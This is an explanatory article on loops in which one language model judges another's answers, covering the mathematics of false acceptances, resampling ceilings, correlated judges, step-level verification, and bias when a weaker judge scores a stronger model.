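# Language models judging language models: what limits a loop whose judge is weaker than its generator

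## What a generator and judge loop is, and the two ways a judge can be wrong

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. It can also comment on text, so developers often have one model mark another's work, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". When the marks decide what happens next, the two models form a loop. The generator writes the answer, and the judge, also called a verifier, validator or evaluator, scores, accepts or rejects it. The judge is often the weaker model, meaning that it solves fewer of the task's problems unaided. Model size is only a rough guide to which model is weaker.

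The practice took its present form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Several groups, including theirs, had already tried the idea, but this was the first systematic study of it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare chatbot answers and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. However, the study measured agreement with preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

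### One question through the loop

One question in *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. The right answer is $10. Suppose the generator treats 50 minutes as half an hour and answers $6. The judge reads the question and the answer, may write out some reasoning, and gives a verdict, which may be "correct" or "incorrect", or a score from 1 to 10.

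If the judge accepts the answer, $6, the simplest system returns it to the user and stops. If the judge rejects it, the system can sample new answers until the judge accepts one, which is called resampling. In a variant called best-of-N selection, the system samples N answers at the start and keeps the one with the highest score. The system can also pass the judge's criticism back to the generator, which then rewrites its answer (self-refinement). Developers sometimes use the loop to produce training data instead of answering a user. Song and colleagues describe that case as a cycle: sample many answers, keep those whose scores clear a threshold, train the generator further on them, and repeat with the new generator.

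Loops of this kind are now routine engineering. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) is a short recipe in which one model call writes a response and another evaluates it and feeds back comments. A more recent example is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a user can type /goal and a condition. According to Anthropic, a small, fast model then reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent continues, using the judge's reason as guidance.

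That judge does not run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command that finishes without errors. The judge then only has to read a result that an ordinary program produced. If the condition is instead that a design document is convincing, the verdict depends entirely on the models. The system is then a self-evaluating loop, in which model verdicts alone decide what it keeps, retries, revises or trains on.

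### Who judges whom

There are three ways to fill the two roles, and money and waiting time explain most of the choices.

By default, /goal typically pairs a large generator with a small judge. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5, a large model, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists that small model at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At those rates, Opus writes a 10,000-token answer for 20 cents, and Haiku reads it for a tenth of a cent. Above 100,000 tokens, which a long agent session can reach, Haiku's prices are five times higher but still an eighth of Opus's. A small model also usually replies faster, which shortens the loop's wait for each verdict.

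When Haiku generates and Opus judges, Haiku writes the same 10,000 tokens for half a cent and Opus reads them for 4 cents. The judge is now the expensive part, but if its verdict is short, the whole exchange costs about a quarter of what it would cost to have Opus write the answer, so four attempts use up the saving. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* saves money in a similar way. A cheaper model writes the full output and consults a stronger one as it works, and the stronger model writes only a few hundred words of advice, without giving a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) observes that when developers do want a verdict, they often use the strongest model they can get.

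One model can also be both generator and judge. The developer then doesn't need a second model, and at the frontier there may be no alternative. Song and colleagues point out that the developer of the best available model has no stronger one to use, and that human marking is too expensive at scale. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends using a second agent with a fresh context at least for the reviewing, so that the first agent's reasoning does not sway it. It also recommends smaller models for routine work and the most capable model for judgement calls. This seems slightly inconsistent with the small default judge in /goal, unless the user's condition leaves very little to judge.

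### Four outcomes, and a misleading 90%

To measure how good a judge is, we need to know the correct verdict, called the ground truth, which can come from an answer key, a formal check or expert marking. The judge can be wrong in two ways, by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one.

Researchers therefore report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which equals one minus the true negative rate.

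A single figure for "agreement with the ground truth" combines the two rates and can hide a large difference between them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the generators and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

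Round this to 100 answers, 92 right and 8 wrong, and give the judge rates of 96% and 25%:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (92) | 88 (true positives) | 4 (false rejections) |
| Answer is wrong (8) | 6 (false acceptances) | 2 (true negatives) |

The judge agrees with the ground truth on 90 of 100 answers but misses six of the eight errors. A judge that accepted every answer would agree on 92 and catch no errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that such a judge would give the model under test a perfect score, whatever the model's true accuracy.

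The strictest judge in the experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, and accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback, the least of any. On the same 100 answers, it would catch about four of the eight errors and reject 15 right answers. Its agreement, the usual headline figure, would fall to about 81, so it would look worse even though it finds twice as many errors. The rates are out of date, since they come from models from 2025 and earlier on one fiddly task, but the arithmetic applies to any judge whose generator is mostly right.

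Agreement also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, even when the judge stays the same. On 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the first judge's agreement drops from 90% to about 60%. Balanced accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues use, avoids this by taking the unweighted average of the two rates. The first judge scores about 60% on either set of answers, compared with 50% for the judge that accepts everything.

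Which error does more harm depends on the loop. With resampling, a false rejection leads to one more attempt, whereas a false acceptance ends the loop and returns a wrong answer. A false rejection is more dangerous in self-refinement, because the generator then has to change a correct answer. In training, every wrong answer the judge accepts becomes an example to imitate.

### Is checking easier than producing?

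Anyone who uses a weak judge with a strong generator assumes that checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example. Filling in a grid takes search and backtracking, while checking a finished one takes a single look at each row, column and box. Zhou and colleagues cite factoring as another example. Finding the prime factors of a long number is hard, but multiplying them together to check is trivial.

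Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* places tasks along a range according to how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. At one end are Sudoku and crosswords, which are much easier to check than to solve. In the middle are tasks such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking roughly means doing the sum again. At the far end are tasks that are harder to check than to do: an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. One of the conditions behind it is low noise, meaning that verdicts closely track the quality of solutions. A judge with a high false acceptance rate does not meet this condition.

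Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and so is checking a program with good test cases. Some of the best examples of easy checking depend on this preparation, and a model judge often has neither a key nor tests. A given language model may also be unable to carry out a check that is easy in principle. When Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four Sudokus, only the largest models gained anything by checking their own solutions.

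Checking an answer to a trivia question is no easier than producing one, at least when the judge works from memory, because both depend on whether the model learned the same fact in training. Song and colleagues found that self-checking improved accuracy on a set of such questions by less than one percentage point at every model size. Checking can be easier than answering if the judge has a search engine. Wei's example is BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions can take hundreds of web pages to answer, although a direct search often confirms a proposed answer much faster.

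A resampling loop also helps a weak judge, because the judge doesn't have to settle every case. It can reject every doubtful answer until the generator produces one that is plainly right, provided the generator eventually does. However, the judge will still accept wrong answers that look plainly right.

### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues turned the intuition into a quantity that one can measure. The generation-verification gap is the gain in average quality when a judge's scores filter or reweight a generator's answers:

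$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here *f* is the generator and *g* is the judge. *J(f)* is the average quality of the generator's answers, which is its accuracy if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The judge gives each answer a score, *u_g*, and the function *w* turns the score into a weight. In plain filtering, the weight is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the reweighted generator, *f[w(u_g)]*, each answer's probability is its original probability times its weight, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

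Their worked example uses five answers to the babysitting question.

| Working | Ground truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.833 hours × $12 = $10 | right | accept |
| 5/6 of an hour × $12 = $10 | right | accept |
| 0.5 hours × $12 = $6 | wrong | reject |
| $0.20 a minute × 50 = $10 | right | reject |
| 0.5 hours × $12 = $6, plus a $2 bonus = $8 | wrong | accept |

Three of the five answers are right, so the generator's accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts three answers, of which two are right, so accuracy after filtering is 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Filtering helps a little even though the judge makes both kinds of error: it rejects a correct per-minute calculation and accepts an answer that invents a bonus. A perfect judge would have produced a gap of 40 points. If the verdicts on the first and third answers were swapped, accuracy after filtering would be 33.3%, a gap of minus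 26.7 points, so filtering with a bad enough judge is worse than not filtering.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. In the example, the relative gap is 6.7 divided by 40, or about 17%.

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar phrase, "generator-verifier gap", more loosely, for the general claim that models can often correctly judge answers they could not have produced. Song and colleagues' gap is a number for one generator, one judge and one task, and it can be zero or negative.

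### What might set the ceiling

A loop's ceiling is the best result it can reach with a given generator and judge, however many rounds or samples it uses. Does the judge's limited ability set that ceiling? If so, is the relevant ability the judge's skill at solving the problems, or something else?

People often choose the strongest available model as judge. Zhou and colleagues note that this assumes models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging answers, and they cite several studies that found the two abilities correlated. But either ability can exist without the other. A program that checks grids against the rules of Sudoku can approve ones it could never have filled in. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary maths problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. They had it compare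 two smaller models' answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when they told it to reason step by step first, and to 3 when they gave it a reference answer.

Twenty trials with a model from 2023 can't establish a rate, but in them the same model judged the same questions much better or much worse depending on how the experimenters set up the comparison. The formula for the gap allows for this, because it includes only the scores the judge gives to this generator's answers, not the judge's own success at solving the problems. Experiments are needed to measure how closely judging ability and solving ability are related in practice.

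## The mathematics of filtering and retrying with a judge that errs

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, it accepts 760 right answers and 64 wrong ones, so 92% of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts 83% of the wrong answers instead, it lets 166 of them through, and only 82% of the accepted answers are right, about two percentage points more than without a judge.

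Write *b* for the generator's accuracy, *T* for the true positive rate and *F* for the false acceptance rate. A share *bT* of all answers is right and accepted, and a share *(1 − b)F* is wrong and accepted, so

$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} = \frac{bT}{bT + (1-b)F}$$

The formula is easier to read in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. This generator's odds are 4, and the judge multiplies them by *T/F*, which is about 3 for the first judge and 1.14 for the second. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calls this rule the verification odds law.

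This formula, like the one for the generation-verification gap, doesn't include the judge's own success at solving the problems. If *T* equals *F*, the judge adds nothing, however well it can solve them. To raise this generator's accuracy from 80% to 99%, the judge would have to multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 25, so with a true positive rate of 95% it could accept no more than 4% of wrong answers. The strictest judge in Jain and colleagues' experiment accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

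### Why more attempts don't raise the limit

A resampling loop always ends on an accepted answer. Each new answer faces the same judge with the same error rates, so the accepted answer is right 92% of the time whether it came first or fiftieth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance that the loop has returned a right answer within *N* attempts:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = bT, \quad s = bT + (1-b)F$$

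Here *s* is the chance that the judge accepts any one answer, and *a/s* is the accuracy of accepted answers. With the first judge above, the chance that the loop returns a correct answer is 76% after one attempt, 89% after two and just under 92% after three. More attempts bring it closer to 92.2% but never past it.

The 76% is lower than the 80% that the generator scores without a judge, because the judge has rejected some right answers and the loop has not yet replaced them. Iyengar found the same effect in public data from a coding agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, filtering through a model judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

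False rejections lower the accuracy of accepted answers even when the loop can retry without limit. If *F* stays at 32% and *T* drops from 95% to 50%, that accuracy falls from 92% to 86%. Each false rejection leads to another attempt, which may produce a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent and that *b*, *T* and *F* stay fixed. That is reasonable for one question, as long as the loop draws fresh answers and doesn't show the generator the judge's comments. It is a poor assumption across a set of questions, because some are much harder than others.

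### Hard problems lower the limit

In an extreme case, the generator always solves 800 of the 1,000 questions and never solves the other 200. Its accuracy is still 80%, but any answer the judge accepts on those 200 questions is wrong. After one attempt per question, the first judge has accepted 760 right answers and 64 wrong ones, so 92% of what the loop returns is right, as before. After ten attempts, the loop has returned all 800 right answers and about 196 wrong ones, and its accuracy has fallen back to 80%. Stopping work on each question after the first rejection would have been better.

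Real cases are less extreme, but the effect is in the same direction. If *T* and *F* are the same on every problem and *T* is larger, a mix of easy and hard problems always has a lower ceiling than equally hard problems with the same average success rate. Generators' success rates vary widely from problem to problem. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solved an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

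### Can a weak generator catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a cheap model often can't match an expensive one, even with many attempts. If a strong model's first attempts are right more often than the weak model's answers that the judge accepts, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts, because more attempts do not change the accuracy of those accepted answers. The argument assumes only that the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers and that the loop has no other way to detect them.

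They tested this on programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The judge was the benchmarks' own unit tests, short programs that run the code on sample inputs and compare the results, rather than a language model. For ground truth they used extended versions of the benchmarks with many more tests. One task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converted each number to an integer, and it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

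Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 answers per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models that ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The weaker the model, the larger the share of wrong answers among those the tests accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. These models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on the choice of models. The tests never rejected a right answer in this set-up, which is unusual for a judge.

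Iyengar later analysed their HumanEval data and found what seems to be the opposite relationship. The share of wrong answers that passed the tests rose with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, because a strong generator makes fewer errors but the ones it makes are harder to catch. Suppose a weak generator is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong answers, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong answers. Then 88% of the weak generator's accepted answers are right, compared with 97% of the strong one's.

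So the false acceptance rate depends on both the generator and the judge, and a developer who upgrades the generator has to measure it again. For judges that give scores, resetting the acceptance threshold may be enough. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, to score wrong maths answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When the threshold was set separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.

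### The best number of attempts

Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a loop should stop. For each generator, they model every task as either easy or hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

If we average the difficulty first, the generator is right 56% of the time, and the formula predicts that 84% of accepted answers will be right. The correct calculation treats easy and hard tasks separately. Accepted answers are right 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, so unlimited resampling gives 72% overall.

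A rejection is also evidence that the task is hard. In this model, one rejection raises that probability from 42% to 83%. After that, most of the tasks still in the loop are hard ones, where the next accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a second attempt is worth making but not a third, even if attempts took no compute.

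Stroebl and colleagues found similarly small numbers when they measured real answers. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. If the penalty is high enough, it is better not to use the generator at all. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, false acceptances built up much more slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

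### Judges that give scores

A judge that gives a score instead of a verdict lets the developer choose how strict to be by setting a threshold for acceptance. A lenient threshold accepts nearly everything, so *T* and *F* are both close to 100%, and a very strict one accepts almost nothing, so both are close to zero. Plotting *T* against *F* for every threshold gives the judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

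Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for any one question, the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N selection depends only on the generator's accuracy and this curve. For resampling, each point on the curve gives an accuracy through the formula for accepted answers. As the threshold tightens, the point moves towards the corner where both rates are zero. What matters there is the ratio between them, which is the slope of the curve at that corner. With *m* for the slope, the limit is

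$$\frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)}$$

The slope *m* is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. For a generator that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 92% when *m* is 3 and 99% when *m* is 30. The limit is 100% only if the judge scores some right answers higher than every wrong answer.

Best-of-N selection approaches the same limit as the batch grows, because the winning score tends to rise, which has much the same effect as tightening a threshold. With small batches, accuracy depends on the whole curve. For example, a judge might choose between two answers from the same generator and score a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time. Both answers are right 64% of the time, and exactly one is right 32% of the time, so the system returns a right answer in 64% + 0.9 × 32%, or about 93%, of cases.

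A larger batch never lowers accuracy if the judge's ROC curve is concave, meaning that each loosening of the threshold lets in a worse mix of right and wrong answers than the one before. Under the same condition, resampling does at least as well as best-of-N selection for the same average number of samples. The condition fails if, for example, some kind of wrong answer gets the highest scores. A larger batch is then more likely to contain such an answer, which the judge will pick.

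The reliability of top scores varies by task. Iyengar combined many judges into one score and picked the highest-scoring answer to each question on two benchmarks. On MATH-500, which contains competition maths problems, this answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking at random among the answers that a judge accepted. On GPQA, which contains hard science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge's verdict.

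Accuracy with a few samples is also a poor guide to accuracy with many, because it depends mostly on parts of the curve other than the corner that sets the limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that without some knowledge of the curve's shape, the same early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy close to zero or close to 100%. They saw a milder version of this problem when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered grade-school maths problems and two larger models from the same family, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, judged its answers. The two judges did equally well when the system drew few samples, and the larger one pulled ahead only when it drew more. A developer who compared them on best-of-2 might well have chosen the cheaper judge and lost accuracy when drawing more samples.

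The theorems cover single questions with a fixed generator and judge, although Dorner and colleagues found the same patterns when they averaged over whole benchmarks. The theorems also cover an idealised form of training. If reinforcement learning rewards a generator for answers that a fixed judge accepts, with only a tiny penalty for drifting from the original model, the best the generator can learn is to reproduce the answers that resampling would have returned. This training reduces the compute needed to run the loop but does not change the highest accuracy the loop can reach.

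### Several judges in a row

If one judge multiplies the odds by *T/F*, a second might multiply them again, which is the main result of Aksu's *Odds Law*. In its worked example, the generator is right 55% of the time. Each judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and so multiplies the odds by 4. If the system returns an answer only when every judge accepts it, accuracy rises to 83% with one judge, 95% with two, 98.7% with three and 99.9% with five. The share of wrong answers shrinks exponentially with the number of judges.

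The extra generation required looks modest. A right answer passes all five judges only about a third of the time, so the system has to generate five or six answers on average for each one it returns. On these figures, a developer could build a very reliable system out of mediocre judges.

The result assumes that, once we know whether an answer is right or wrong, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Aksu states this assumption explicitly and also proves that judges who all read the same evidence cannot together do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. The assumption can fail because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. A judge that has accepted a convincing wrong answer is likely to accept it again, and so is another judge with similar training.

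Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens then. Each wrong answer has its own probability, α, of passing a check, where a check is one verdict from one judge. It passes *k* checks with probability α^k. Let *m_k* be the average of α^k over all the generator's wrong answers, and *p₀* the generator's accuracy. If the checks never reject a right answer, the accuracy of answers that pass all *k* checks is

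$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k}$$

This is the formula for accepted answers again, with *T* equal to 1 and *m_k* in place of *F*. If α is 30% for every wrong answer, *m_k* is 0.3 to the power *k*, and the result is the Odds Law. Han compares this with a case where α still averages 30% but varies between answers enough that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The generator is right half the time.

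| Number of checks | Accuracy if checks are independent | Accuracy with correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

In this example, the designer expects 99.8% of the answers that pass all five checks to be correct, but only 95.3% are, so the system returns about twenty times as many wrong answers as expected. This happens because the 30% of wrong answers that pass the first check are mostly convincing ones, which later checks are also more likely to pass. The second check passes 51% of the wrong answers that reach it, the third 62% and the fifth 74%.

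In the table, accuracy still rises slowly towards 100%, but it would level off below that if some errors escaped every check. Suppose these make up a tenth of all errors and the generator is right half the time. However many checks the system adds, *m_k* can't fall below 0.1, so accuracy can't exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%.

Extra checks can also lower accuracy if they sometimes reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, the average check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but right answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong ones that do. Accuracy rises to 78.7% with five checks, then falls to about 62% with twenty. Han suggests that a loop that can retry avoids this, because a false rejection then only adds time. That seems too optimistic, since the formula for accepted answers already assumes unlimited retries and still depends on *T*.

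Han's model treats all the checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one judge better than a mixture of different judges. All of the tests use synthetic data, so they show that the method can recover correlations Han built into the data, but not how large the correlations are in practice. They also show that the ceiling is hard to measure. It was 91% when a tenth of errors always passed, and 100% when the same tenth passed 97% of the time. These two cases looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer, and it took about fifty to tell them apart.

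Iyengar reports figures from real judges in a system that takes a majority vote instead of requiring every judge to agree. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Moving from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Extra verdicts lower the ceiling whenever they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, which happened on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, extra verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system drew 64 answers per question. Voting strengthened the judges' majority opinion, so it helped only where the majority was usually right.

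### Judging each step

A judge can also score an answer before it is finished. In beam search, the generator writes several versions of the next step, the judge scores each partial solution, and the system continues from the few with the highest scores. The aim is to avoid wasting compute on solutions that have already gone wrong.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using generators and judges with 7 billion parameters. They measured coverage, the share of problems on which at least one finished solution is right. On grade-school problems, with a judge trained to mark individual steps, beam search led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced a single solution. At 16 solutions it was behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. The reversal was larger on harder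 problems. On the hardest level of MATH, with a judge trained to predict whether a partial solution would end in a right answer, beam search went from 7 points ahead to 24 points behind.

The judge was the main cause: in 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the second kind of judge, Yu and colleagues found a point where the generator had produced at least one workable partial solution and the judge had discarded every workable one. Repeated sampling discards nothing, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the search, because coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 answers is right, even if no one has identified which. A user who needs one answer might still be better off with the search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* similarly finds, in a theoretical analysis, that seemingly harmless errors in a step judge can build up into catastrophic failures, and it studies backtracking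 as a remedy.

Judging each step can still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed if the judge is good enough. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the generator has a 50% chance of getting each one right if the earlier steps are right. It produces a fully correct solution about once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect step judge, it can retry each step until that step is right, which takes about 20 step attempts in total. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for judges that have to learn to judge steps and make mistakes while learning. The generator can be weak, or it can be a collection of weak generators that are good at different kinds of step.

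The theorem has demanding conditions. On most problems, the generator must have some minimum chance of producing a correct next step at every point it reaches, so the system still can't solve a problem with a step the generator can never do. The set of judges that training can choose from must include a perfect one. During training, an expert must show the judge where each solution first goes wrong, although a small set of correct solutions can replace the expert if it covers all the correct ways to solve each problem.

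False acceptances determine how often the system returns a wrong solution, while false rejections mostly cause it to give up. Even a low rate of false acceptances adds up over many steps. In the ten-step example, if the judge accepts every correct step and 5% of wrong ones, the system produces a correct solution only 61% of the time. To reach 90%, the judge must accept no more than about 1% of wrong steps.

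Balcan and colleagues also show that the judge should train on the partial solutions that its own decisions lead to, with the expert correcting it. If it trains only on the expert's decisions, its first false rejection can lead the generator to partial solutions that never appeared in training, where the judge may accept a wrong step it has never learned to recognise.

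## The mathematics of measuring a model that is better than its judge

A developer with a new model wants to know how often it is right and whether it beats its competitors. Expert marking is slow and expensive, so an older model often marks the answers instead, and the share it accepts becomes the new model's score. Here the judge's verdicts are used to measure the model rather than to pick answers. The new model is often better than its judge, and *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how much such a judge can contribute.

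They define judge bias as the judge's average score minus the model's true accuracy. With *b* for accuracy, *T* for the true positive rate and *F* for the false acceptance rate, as before,

$$\text{judge bias} = (1-b)F - b(1-T)$$

Wrong answers that the judge accepts raise the score, and right answers that it rejects lower it. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers (*T*) and 32% of wrong ones (*F*) gives a score of 82.4% to a model that is right 80% of the time, and 91.9% to one that is right 95% of the time. The 15-point gap shrinks to about 9.5 points, but the better model still comes first. This order is only guaranteed if *T* and *F* are the same for both models.

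### How a judge can reverse the true order

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It then marks two other models by comparing their answers with its own. Both models are right wherever the judge is right.

| | On the judge's 80 right answers | On the judge's 20 wrong answers | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 right | 10 right, 10 wrong | 90 | 90 |
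| Model B | 80 right | 15 right, 5 wrong | 95 | 85 |

When the judge is wrong on a yes-or-no question, it rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one, because there is only one wrong answer. A model therefore loses a point each time it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong. If the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, a perfect model would score 80 and an exact copy of the judge would score 100. Dorner and colleagues proved more generally that, on yes-or-no questions, if every model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge's scores rank the models in exactly the reverse of their true order.

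With more than two answer options, a model and a judge can choose different wrong answers, and the judge then correctly rejects the model's answer. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, model A scores 86 and model B 83, so the order is still reversed but the gap is smaller. That rate is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance.

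The less realistic assumption is that the better models are right on every question the judge gets right. Real models fit it only roughly, and the judge usually distorts their order rather than reversing it. When Kim and colleagues used judge models' own answers as the answer key, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones. Llama-3 70B was right on 79% of the questions in the MMLU knowledge benchmark, but when Dorner and colleagues had it mark the ten leading models of July 2024, it scrambled their ranking. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the ranking almost intact.

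Marking answers against the judge's own is an unfavourable case, because a judge that reads an answer and works through it might recognise a right answer it would not have found. But that kind of judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the judges' scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between *T* and *F* was 9 and 18 points for Gemma, and 38 and 53 points for Qwen.

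### Why high agreement doesn't prevent it

In the yes-or-no example, the judge's agreement rate with the ground truth, *bT + (1 − b)(1 − F)*, is 80% for both models, but the judge bias is zero for model A and minus 10 points for model B.

Agreement limits the size of the bias but not its direction. If a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of answers, the other 10% could all be false acceptances for one model and all false rejections for another. The first model's score would be 10 points too high and the second's 10 points too low, so the judge could rank the second model lower even if it were almost 20 points better. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the right order for two models that are 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of them. This is a worst case, and real biases partly cancel, but a developer can't tell from a high agreement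 rate whether they do.

High agreement with the correct labels and zero bias don't show that a judge's verdicts contain any information about which answers are right. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the model's score is exactly right and the verdicts agree with the correct labels 82% of the time.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found a related problem in simulated experiments with numerical scores. For many standard measures of agreement, the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement between judge and humans was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

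### Removing the bias with expert labels

A few expert labels are enough to remove the bias. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of a large number of model B's answers. Experts then mark a random sample of 400 more, which the judge also marks. On those 400, the experts accept 94% and the judge 84%, so the judge's score is about 10 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 95%. This method is prediction-powered inference. With *N* answers that only the judge has marked and *n* that both have marked,

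$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

where *s* is the expert's mark (1 or 0) and *s̃* is the judge's. The estimate is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, so with enough expert labels it puts models in the right order.

The correction can still be very imprecise. The judge and the experts disagree on a fifth of model B's answers, so it varies a lot from one sample of 400 to another. Its variance per label is 0.19, compared with 0.0475 for the experts' marks alone, so a developer who used it would need four times as many expert labels for the same precision as one who ignored the judge. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight that minimises the variance. If the verdicts are useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate is the experts' average.

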